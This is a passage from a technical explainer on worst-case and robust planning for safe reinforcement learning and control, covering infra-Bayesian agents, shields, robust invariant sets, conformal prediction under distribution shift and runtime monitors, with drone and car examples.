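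| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Each such pull then adds 9.6 to the expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

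Always pulling the better arm has a regret of 960 in a risky world, and always avoiding it has a regret of 40 in a safe one, so avoiding it has the lower average regret when more than 4% of worlds are risky. A Bayesian that expected 10% of worlds to be risky would also avoid the trap once it knew which arm was better. The gap in the table is large because the Bayesian's prior was wrong by a factor of 99 and on the wrong side of the 4% threshold. The experiment doesn't test what happens when realizability fails, since the Bayesian's hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds. It shows that an agent without a prior for the risk can avoid the damage caused by a very bad prior, but misses most of the reward when the world is safe.

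So far the program works only with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and it chooses from a fixed list of candidate policies. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large hypothesis classes, neural networks and multi-step decisions to future work. Their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. In a safe world, it keeps losing 0.4 each time it pulls the worse arm.

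## Why plan for the worst case when safety is at stake?

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap in worlds that had one, but gave up most of its reward in worlds that didn't. A designer might accept that trade for several reasons. Some justify a model without probabilities, while others justify only a range of probabilities.

### Failures that are permanent or too rare to count

Some failures end the task for good. A drone that hits a building cannot finish its delivery or make any others. Small risks also add up over many flights. A drone with a 0.1% chance of crashing on each flight has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 flights.

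The permanence of a crash does not by itself justify a worst-case rule. An ordinary MDP can represent the crash as a high-cost state with no way out, and a planner that minimises expected cost will account for it. Permanence matters more for learning, because an agent cannot learn how likely a fatal mistake is by making it repeatedly. The designer therefore needs a model before the agent acts.

The probabilities for that model are often hard to get. If each flight has a crash probability of $p$, the chance of $n$ flights without a crash is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A thousand safe flights therefore rule out only crash probabilities above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out anything above one in a million, the designer would need about three million safe flights under the same conditions.

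Still, a thousand safe flights put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the probability of a crash, and a robust MDP can use that limit. Scarce data therefore support planning with a set of distributions. They support planning with only a set of possible outcomes when the limit is too high to change the decision. Suppose a risky route saves 1 unit of cost per flight. If a crash costs more than about 333 units, the 0.3% limit is too high to justify the risk, so the planner avoids the route, just as it would if it knew only that a crash was possible.

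### Opponents, new conditions and single runs

Past frequencies are a poor guide when another agent is looking for weaknesses. A thousand safe flights are little evidence that a drone is safe once somebody has worked out how to jam its radio. Since an opponent can pick the most damaging move available, a set of outcomes is a natural model of its behaviour. The opponent does not control the wind, so a stochastic game can model the opponent with a set of moves and the wind with a probability distribution. The planner then doesn't have to plan for the worst possible wind as well.

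Conditions may also change without any hostility. Suppose strong gusts occurred on 1% of training days but 20% of winter days. A model that uses the training frequency will be wrong in winter, but the list "gust or no gust" will still cover what can happen. If the designer knows that gusts will occur on at most 20% of days, a set of distributions is enough. If no such limit is available, a set of outcomes is more suitable. Neither kind of set helps with something the designer left out, such as a new crane on the route.

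A designer may also want a guarantee for every run instead of a good average. Dave and colleagues give water reservoirs and power systems as examples where failure is critical. A set of distributions cannot guarantee that every run will succeed if each distribution allows some chance of failure, even one in a billion. Few airline passengers, though, would care about the difference between a guaranteed safe landing and a reliably estimated one-in-a-billion risk. A guarantee for every run therefore matters most when nobody can trust the estimate of the risk.

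Sometimes no policy can guarantee safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. Sensors also fail occasionally. A model without sensor failures is too optimistic, but one in which the sensors may always fail can leave the drone unable to do anything useful. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the probability of a safety violation, usually over a fixed number of steps, because even a tiny unavoidable risk at each step makes a violation certain in the long run.

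### A shield around a learner

A *shield* is a filter that prevents a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. The agent may be a neural network that comes with no guarantees. The shield needs a model only of the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

The designer first builds a nondeterministic abstraction. It leaves out irrelevant features, such as the temperature or the drone's destination, and may group many detailed states into one. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the abstract state that represents the real state $x$. Whenever action $a$ can take the environment from $x$ to $x'$, the abstraction must include the corresponding transition:

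$$\varphi(x') \in T(\varphi(x), a).$$

Extra transitions do no harm except to make the shield more cautious.

A planner then computes the safe region $S$ by working backwards from the failures, as in the earlier section on agents that see the state. In each safe state $s$, the shield allows the actions whose outcomes all lie in the region:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : \emptyset \neq T(s,a) \subseteq S \,\}.$$

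Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone on a grid. In a simplified version, the drone can move one cell north or east, and the wind can turn either move into a diagonal one. A building occupies cells 5A and 5B, and everything north of row B is open air where the drone can stay safe.

| Cell | North may lead to | East may lead to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B, 5B | 5A, 5B | neither |
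| 4B | 4C, 5C | 5B, 5C | north |
| 3A | 3B, 4B | 4A, 4B | north |

Cell 4A is unsafe because either move from it may end in the building. The shield therefore blocks the move east from 3A, although that move cannot itself cause a crash.

A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of allowed actions to pick from. A *post-shield* lets the learner pick any action and replaces unsafe choices, for example changing "east" in cell 3A to "north". Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but they can disrupt learning if the learner credits the reward to the action it picked instead of the one the drone carried out.

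An agent that starts in the safe region never leaves it, because every safe state has at least one allowed action and allowed actions lead only to safe states. This guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards, however badly the learner chooses among the allowed actions. The learner can still maximise its average reward within these limits. The designer uses worst-case planning only for safety, which sacrifices less reward than planning the whole task that way.

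In one of Könighofer and colleagues' experiments, a drone delivers packages while avoiding a second drone. The shield is based on a model in which the second drone tries to collide with the first. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, though the unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

When the probabilities are known, a small risk can be worth taking. In another experiment, the wind had a known 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the researchers tried shields that limited the risk of a crash over 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With the 0% limit, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With the 3% and 5% limits, it flew between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the 0% limit or no shield.

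Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report similar results with a software library that connects shields to standard learning tools. In one grid world, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shielded agent soon learned to do this, but the unshielded one did not learn to avoid capture effectively. In another, the agent could slip into lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training, while agents with shields set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1% fell in only a few times.

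These comparisons favour the shield, because it is given a correct model of the danger, while the unshielded agent has to discover the danger. The tasks are also small. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores every abstract state separately, so it cannot handle large state spaces.

### Dividing up a limited risk

A shield that allows some risk is harder to build than one that allows none. Suppose an agent acts four times, and its total risk of crashing must not exceed 10%. Each time, it can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which has a 10% chance of causing a crash. In an example like this, Könighofer and colleagues consider a shield that allows B whenever the best continuation keeps the future risk within the limit. Since the agent could always take A from then on, this shield allows B every time. An agent that keeps taking B crashes with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

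This problem does not arise with a set of outcomes. B might cause a crash, so the shield always blocks it. A state is either safe or not, regardless of how much risk the agent has already taken, so the shield needs no memory.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield with a risk limit cannot in general be both safe and maximally permissive (never interfering with a policy that meets the limit). Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk of death must be at most 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, an agent that takes it in both is certain to die. If the shield blocks it in either room, it interferes with the policy that takes it only in that room. The shield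 observes only the room the agent enters, so its decision cannot depend on what the agent would have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues therefore aim for a safe shield that cannot allow any more policies without breaking the limit. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices the agent tried to make, provided the most dangerous policy it would then allow still meets the limit. They tested it on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and a battery-management task. The table shows results at a 20% risk limit for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety.

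| Task | Failure rate without a shield | Actions allowed by a shield with no risk | Actions allowed by the online shield | Failure rate with the online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Drone, smaller map | 24.0% | 20.7% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Drone, larger map | 91.2% | 16.0% | 73.3% | 19.7% |
| Battery | 47.9% | 77.1% | 87.0% | 6.2% |

The gain was smaller with stricter limits. With a 5% limit, the online shield still allowed only 2% of the agent's actions in the corridor and about 25% on the larger drone map. The share of allowed actions does not measure how useful those actions are.

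An agent can get around the conflict by announcing in advance how it will divide up its risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a risk budget $y$, which initially equals the total limit. When it picks an action $a$, it also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to each possible next state. A failure state needs a budget of 1, and any other state needs at least an upper bound on the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee from there. For a choice without randomisation, the shield checks that

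$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \le y.$$

In the example with four actions, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. Taking B once uses all of it, since $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 0.1$, and the agent must then take A. In the example with two rooms, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other. The shield can therefore accept either policy that takes one fatal action and still rule out the policy that takes both.

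The formula takes a maximum because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do not assume that the designer knows the probabilities. They estimate the probabilities from 10 to 20,000 simulated samples for each state and action, and compute intervals that contain all the true values with 95% confidence. The shield then protects against the worst probabilities in those intervals.

They compared this with a shield that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman. The robust shields met the risk limit whenever there was enough data to build them. The shields with exact estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes, even when the agent earned a high reward. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. With more data, agents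 using robust shields earned nearly as much reward as when the probabilities were fully known. They checked safety on only 15 episodes in each of three training runs, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof. The results support using sets of distributions when there is some data but not much.

### Robust invariant sets, tubes and reachability

Control engineers protect systems with continuous states in much the same way. A *robust invariant set* is a set $C$ of states that the controller can keep the system inside, whatever the disturbance. For every $x$ in $C$, there must be an allowed input $u$ such that $f(x,u,w)$ is also in $C$ for every $w$ in $W$.

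Take the system

$$x' = 2x + u + w, \qquad |u| \le 3, \quad |w| \le 1,$$

which fails if $|x|$ exceeds 10. The largest robust invariant set is the interval from −2 to 2. From $x = 2$, the input −3 brings the next state to between 0 and 2. From 2.1, even the strongest input cannot prevent the disturbance from pushing the state to 2.2, then 2.4, then 2.8, and past 10 on the seventh step. The system is therefore already unsafe at 2.1, far from the actual limit.

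The planner can find this set by working backwards. The controller can guarantee staying within 10 of zero for one more step only if it starts within 6. To guarantee staying within 6, it must start within 4. Repeating the calculation gives limits of 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. A shield can use the resulting set directly. At $x = 1$, only inputs from −3 to −1 are safe, so if the learner picks 0, the shield can change it to −1.

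*Tube model predictive control* separates planning from the correction of disturbances. At each step, the controller plans a short path for a system without disturbances, carries out the first input and plans again. A correction keeps the real state inside a "tube" around the planned path. If $z$ is the planned state and $v$ the planned input, the controller can use

$$u = v - 2(x - z).$$

The next real state is then $2z + v + w$, which differs from the planned one by at most 1. The correction may need up to 2 of the 3 available units of input, so the plan can use only 1, and the planned state must stay within 9 instead of 10. With so little input, the plan can stay within its limits indefinitely only if $|z| \le 1$. Adding the tube gives $|x| \le 2$, the same region as before, but the controller never has to plan for every sequence of disturbances.

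*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* deals with systems that change continuously in time, $\dot{x} = f(x,u,w)$. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance to the failure region, counted as negative inside it. Let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest distance the system will reach between time $t$ and the end $T$ if the controller tries to keep it large and the disturbance tries to make it small. Then $V(x,T) = \ell(x)$ and

$$\min\Bigl\{\ell(x) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,w)\Bigr\} = 0.$$

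Either the system is already at its closest point to failure, or the value $V$ stays constant as both sides make their best moves. The agent can avoid failure until time $T$ if and only if $V$ is above zero. Computers usually solve this equation on a grid, which quickly becomes too large as dimensions are added. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion.

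Researchers have combined such methods with learning. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) build shields for robots with continuous states and actions, and address the risk that a shield leaves the robot with no safe action. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that keeps the agent within a set of states with high probability. The method enlarges the set using some of the data and certifies the result using the rest, so the certificate does not depend on the data used to choose the set.

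### Finding faults in a trained policy

A designer may also have a policy that was trained without a shield. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find which of the policy's decisions are dangerous.

Some failures are unavoidable, so a failure alone does not show that the policy made a mistake. Jain and colleagues therefore define a *bug* as a state from which the policy might fail even though a safe policy exists. A *fault* is a decision in a safe state that might lead to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates into a wall, the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, because the policy was already heading for an avoidable crash. The fault is the decision after which a crash could no longer be ruled out.

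The search for faults begins with *fuzzing*, which means running the policy on many test cases to try to make it fail. The program simulates the policy and steers the random outcomes towards failure, using a rough measure of how far each state is from the failure condition. Jain and colleagues ran five versions of this method 1,000 times on each test problem. The steered versions found many more failures than purely random sampling, although none found any in the block-stacking task.

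The program then uses algorithms such as TarjanSafe to check which states along a failing run were safe. Most checks took a fraction of a second. By going backwards through the run, the program can find the faults, which are the decisions that took the agent out of the safe region. TarjanSafe identified at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. Any failing run that starts in a safe state must contain a fault, because the agent has to leave the safe region at some point. The remaining runs must therefore have started in an unsafe state or been too hard to analyse within the limits on time and memory.

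For the new benchmarks, Jain and colleagues chose the best-performing neural network that was not safe, so the figure of 86% does not measure how often learned policies are faulty. They also tested whether a policy could avoid failure by changing at most one decision in any run. For a considerable share of the bugs, one change was not enough. They suggest using the faults to build a shield or to train the policy further, but leave this to future work.

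Fuzzing, like a trained adversary, may miss a failure, and it depends on good guidance. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) examined a fuzzing method that favours situations unlike those it has already tried. The method found faults, but it found more with this guidance switched off.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its environment, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides assurance that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be absolute or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. It may also depend on a set of world models, or a distribution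 over them, instead of a single one.

A shield is a small example of this approach. Its nondeterministic abstraction is the world model, the list of failure states is the specification, and the algorithm that computes the safe region is the verifier.

The main objection is that nobody may be able to build the world model. A designer can list what might happen to a drone among buildings, but it is harder to list how millions of people might react to an AI system's advice and what they might then do to each other. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a conservative model, which includes more possibilities than can really occur. But if the model lets people react to a message in any way, every message might lead to harm, and no useful system can pass the test. If the modeller rules out some reactions, the guarantee is only as good as the reasons for ruling them out.

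Dalrymple and colleagues respond to part of this objection by noting that the model does not have to be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. This is a good answer for a system with a narrow task. To show that a drone stays out of a restricted area, the verifier needs limits on the wind but not its causes. The answer is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because people can use it for almost anything.

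It can also be hard to connect the model to what a system perceives. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the drone's vision system classifies a glass wall as open air, the shield uses the wrong abstract state and may allow a fatal move, even though its calculations are correct.

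The guarantee is also hard to compute. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

By 2026, researchers were trying to learn the world model instead of writing it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while building a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error, but it presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents.

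The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues already combine a learned model, a formal specification and a proof, but only for small problems. They also need a simulator that can sample every relevant action in every relevant state. The learned intervals describe the simulator, so the guarantee holds in the real world only if the simulator is accurate about everything that matters for safety.

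## Where does the set come from, and what if it is wrong?

Every worst-case guarantee depends on the set containing the actual outcome. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on controlling and verifying physical systems, and extracts 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions behind them. A proof about a model carries over to the real system only if its assumptions hold, yet engineers rarely state them precisely enough to test. Assumptions about sensing and perception are often especially vague.

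### Building the set

Some sets come from *physical limits*. If a pedestrian can run at most 3 metres per second, then two seconds from now they will be within 6 metres of their current position. The designer needs no data on how people behave, but has to assume that the pedestrian won't exceed the limit, for example by getting on a bicycle.

*Expert rules* give smaller sets because they exclude some outcomes that are physically possible. The rule that drivers stop at red lights, for example, gives a correct set only if drivers obey it. An expert can also supply a number, such as the maximum distance between the real and estimated transition probabilities. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lets the designer set this distance from expert knowledge or from statistics.

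A designer who has recorded data can use it to compute a *confidence region*. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method. The designer counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, then turns each count into an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. If an action has never been tried in a state, its intervals run from 0 to 1.

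All the intervals have to be right at once, so the method divides the allowed chance of error among them. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 40,000 transition probabilities. For 95% confidence overall, each interval can have at most a 0.05/40,000 chance of being wrong, or one in 800,000. In the earlier drone example, a thousand safe flights ruled out crash probabilities above about 0.3%. Under this stricter standard, they rule out only those above about 1.35%. The method also assumes that the samples are independent, that the true probabilities never change, and that the list of states is complete.

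*Conformal prediction* needs only a predictor and a record of its errors, not a model of the environment. Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will walk. For each of 99 recorded walks, the designer notes the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during the walk. If the 90th smallest of these errors is 1.2 metres, the car treats any path inside a tube of radius 1.2 metres around its next prediction as possible.

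This works if the new walk is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders of the 100 walks are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With a probability of at least 90% it is among the 90 smallest, and in that case the whole walk stays inside the tube. In general, with $N$ recorded errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the radius is the error with rank

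$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For a 90% tube, the designer needs at least nine recorded walks, since with eight the formula would use the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. A poor predictor makes the tube wider but doesn't invalidate the method. However, the 90% is an average over all walks. If one walk in ten takes place in the rain, the tube could fail on every rainy walk and still meet the target.

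### From data to a guarantee

Let $M$ be the true model, $U$ the set, and $V_M(\pi)$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in $M$. The planner computes the worst-case value

$$V_U(\pi) = \min_{M' \in U} V_{M'}(\pi).$$

If $U$ contains $M$, then $V_U(\pi) \le V_M(\pi)$, because a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it ranges over. The inequality therefore holds at least as often as $U$ contains $M$:

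$$\Pr[\,V_U(\pi) \le V_M(\pi)\,] \;\ge\; \Pr[\,M \in U\,] \;\ge\; 1-\delta.$$

The designer can use the same data to build the set and choose the policy, because the inequality holds for every policy at once when $U$ contains $M$.

The argument for conformal prediction is similar. If the car keeps clear of the whole tube, it can hit the pedestrian only if the pedestrian leaves the tube. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a car that replans at every step. The proof also requires that the car can always find a plan that keeps clear of the tube, but there may be no such plan if the tube is wide.

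Constructing the set this way therefore relies on probability. The planner assumes that $U$ contains the true model and may conclude that a policy never fails, but the designer can claim this only with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if many designers each applied it to their own data, about 95% or more of them would get a set that contains the true model. A designer can't tell from the set alone whether it is one of the wrong ones. Physical limits and expert rules can be wrong too, but they come without an estimate of how likely that is.

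### Too small or too large

The control system from the previous section, $x' = 2x + u + w$ with $|u| \le 3$, shows what happens when the set is wrong. The system fails if $|x|$ exceeds 10, and the designer must assume a limit on the disturbance $w$.

| Assumed limit on the disturbance | Computed safe region |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| more than 1.5 | none |

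Suppose the true limit on the disturbance is 1, but a designer assumes 0.5. The designer will treat 2.5 as a safe state, although the disturbance can push the system from there to 3, 4, 6, 10 and then 18. The designer can't detect the mistake from the calculation. The result looks better than the correct one, because removing outcomes from a set can never worsen the computed worst case. A designer who picks the model with the best guarantee may therefore pick one that omits a possible outcome.

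A designer who assumes a limit of 2 finds no safe region, so a shield would have no actions to allow. If standing still is safe, a set that is too large makes the agent do nothing instead. A delivery robot whose set includes a collapsing floor whenever it moves, but not when it waits, will wait forever. The infra-Bayesian agent that kept pulling the worse arm in safe worlds had a milder form of this problem.

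### Limiting how often things go wrong

A set is often too large because it includes outcomes in which everything goes wrong at once. Suppose a road has 20 segments, each of which takes 1 minute, or 5 minutes if there is a delay. If every segment is delayed, the trip takes 100 minutes. If the designer assumes at most three delays, it takes at most $17 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 5 = 32$ minutes. A cautious driver who could instead take a road that always takes 40 minutes would choose the 20-segment road only if the set is limited to three delays.

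The limit needs justification, and probabilities can also help with this. Suppose each segment has a 2% chance of a delay. The table compares independent delays with delays caused by a storm, which affect either every segment or none.

| Delays allowed | Longest trip, minutes | Chance of more delays, if independent | Chance of more delays, if a storm causes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 33% | 2% |
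| 1 | 24 | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 28 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 32 | 0.06% | 2% |
| 20 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The 32-minute limit fails on about one trip in 1,700 with independent delays, but on one trip in 50 with storms, and the trip then takes 100 minutes. The average trip time (21.6 minutes) and the delay rate of each segment are the same in both cases, so the designer can't use either to tell the cases apart. A limit on the number of delays is therefore an assumption about how delays are related.

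To plan with such a limit, an agent can add the number of remaining deviations to its state. Grand-Clément describes a version for robust MDPs called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice". Nature uses a normal distribution $\hat{P}(s,a)$ except on at most $k$ occasions, when it may pick any distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. With costs, the worst-case value when $k$ deviations remain is

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \max\Bigl\{ E_{\hat{P}(s,a)}\bigl[c + \gamma J_k(s')\bigr],\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} E_P\bigl[c + \gamma J_{k-1}(s')\bigr] \Bigr\},$$

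where $c$ is the cost of the step. When $k = 0$, only the first term remains. The extra work is modest, since a limit of three turns 100 states into 400. But the agent has to know when nature has deviated. A driver notices a delay, whereas an agent that sees only the next state usually can't tell which distribution it came from.

### Linking probabilities and collecting more data

Separate intervals can also make a set too large, as with the ford and the ferry, whose risks depended on the same water level. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of success is a weighted average of the two channels' reliabilities, where the weights are known but the reliabilities are not. Suppose data from other positions show that one channel works between 80% and 90% of the time and the other between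 60% and 80%. At a position the rover has never visited, where success depends equally on both channels, the chance of success must then be between 70% and 85%, whereas a separate interval for that position would run from 0% to 100%.

Because the linked set is not rectangular, Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in somewhat larger sets that are easier to solve. This preserves the guarantee but gives up some of the gain from linking. Links are also limited in what they can achieve with little computation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if ordinary dynamic programming can solve a non-rectangular set, some rectangular set gives the same worst-case values.

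Sometimes the designer knows that parts of a system behave independently. Ten machines that can each be working or broken have 1,024 joint states, but the designer can estimate the probabilities for each machine separately and combine them. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) found in experiments that this could reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude.

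More data shrink the set as well. In *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, the agent recomputes its intervals as it learns. If it has taken an action $n$ times in some state and estimates the probability of an outcome as $\hat{p}$, the true probability may differ from $\hat{p}$ by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{SAT}{\delta},$$

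for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions, 100,000 episodes, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\hat{p} = 0.1$, this margin is 0.18 after 1,000 tries and 0.04 after 10,000. With a probability of at least $1-4\delta$, or 96%, all the intervals are correct in all the episodes, so the agent can replan as often as it likes.

However, the true probabilities must stay fixed. If they have changed since the agent collected its data, more of the old data can make things worse, because it narrows the interval and so makes it more likely to exclude the new value.

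### When the data no longer match the world

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how often sets built from old data contain the right answer on later data, using eight supply-chain tasks such as predicting an order's payment terms. Lee trained models on data from before February 2020, then used data from February to July 2020 to build conformal sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On held-out cases from February to July, the sets contained the right answer 84% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the task. On later data, the range was 12% to 99.9%, and three of the eight tasks were below 22%. The models for two of those three tasks relied mainly on the order's document number, and almost none of the old numbers appeared in the new data.

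Standard tests for a change in the data flagged all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to how far coverage fell. Continual recalibration raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks, but it made the sets much larger. On one task with 459 possible answers, the recalibrated sets contained 74% to 89% of them, which made the sets nearly useless.

A designer can prepare for change by assuming a limit on it. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most $d$ between calibration and deployment. Coverage then falls by at most $d$, so a 90% region still covers at least 85% of cases if $d = 0.05$. The smallest such $d$ is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. *C-GRPO* (2026) tested a limit of this kind on a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems. Coverage stayed well above the guaranteed minimum even on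 graduate-level science questions, though a large shift lowers that minimum and so makes it easier to exceed. The designer still needs a basis for choosing $d$, just as for choosing the original set.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate the shift from something the car can observe, such as traffic density, and widen the tube to match. They tested this method in a simulator with two moving obstacles and ten increasingly unfamiliar environments. With the original calibration, a car that planned its whole route in advance often violated the safety condition. Replanning at every step prevented many of these failures, even when the tubes no longer covered the obstacles' paths. With the wider tubes, coverage stayed at the 90% target and nearly every drive was safe. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge, and their estimates need at least some data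 from the new conditions or similar ones.

The agent can also cause the shift. If a car expects pedestrians to stay within a narrow tube, it drives closer to them, and they react by walking differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a 90% coverage target. When the car calibrated its tube only once, coverage fell to nearly zero. When it recalibrated after each policy change but ignored how pedestrians would react to the next one, coverage was also near zero at first and recovered only once the tube stopped changing. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among several agents that update their safety margins.

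Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution is to start with a wide tube and shrink it gradually, assuming a limit on how strongly others react. If the current radius is $r$ and the latest data support a smaller radius $q$, the next radius is

$$\frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the assumed strength of the reaction. In a test with small drones, $r$ was 8 metres, $q$ was 1.31 and $\kappa$ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. After a few more rounds it was about 1 metre. The drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68 along the way, so the initial caution had cost it about 40% of what it could earn. No method in this test led to a collision, including those without a valid guarantee, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions too.

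### Detecting a broken assumption

A *runtime monitor* checks the assumptions while the system runs. In the control example, it can compute each disturbance as $w = x' - 2x - u$ and raise an alarm if $w$ is outside the assumed limit of ±1. Suppose $w$ is 1.4. If the system was at 0 with input 0, it is now at 1.4. That is inside the safe region for a limit of ±1.5, so the controller can switch to that limit and still guarantee safety. If the system was at 2, the strongest input still leaves it at 2.4, where the controller can no longer guarantee safety even if every later disturbance stays within the original limit.

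*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that a monitor distinguish between assumptions that hold, assumptions that don't, and assumptions whose status is unknown, for instance because a sensor reading is out of date. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that an assumption holds. Periodic checks also can't protect against an assumption that fails between checks, just before an irreversible action.

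Assumptions about probabilities are harder to monitor than limits on what can happen. A fourth delay on the road proves that the limit of three was wrong. But if a car's 90% tube fails twice in a row, that may just be bad luck, since two independent failures have a 1% chance. Five in a row would have a chance of one in 100,000, which is strong evidence that the 90% figure was wrong, but the car may have hit someone by then.

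*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each assumption, which signal to watch, what counts as a violation, how the system should respond and by when, and who is responsible for fixing the problem. It also suggests watching for gradual changes, such as a safety filter that intervenes more and more often.

The simplest response is to stop. The monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) halts a robot at the first violation and rejects every later command. That may be fine for a robot arm at a table, but a drone in the air can't safely switch off its motors. It needs a fallback that is safe under the new conditions, such as a landing site within reach. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one fault can disable both the monitor and the fallback, for example if both rely on the same camera.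 The survey also notes that reaching a safe state does not complete the task.

A monitor can also take the task into account. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that rejects a command if the next state would be unsafe or would make the mission impossible to complete. In tests with deliberately faulty commands, 44% of missions succeeded without a monitor, and this monitor consistently raised the success rate.

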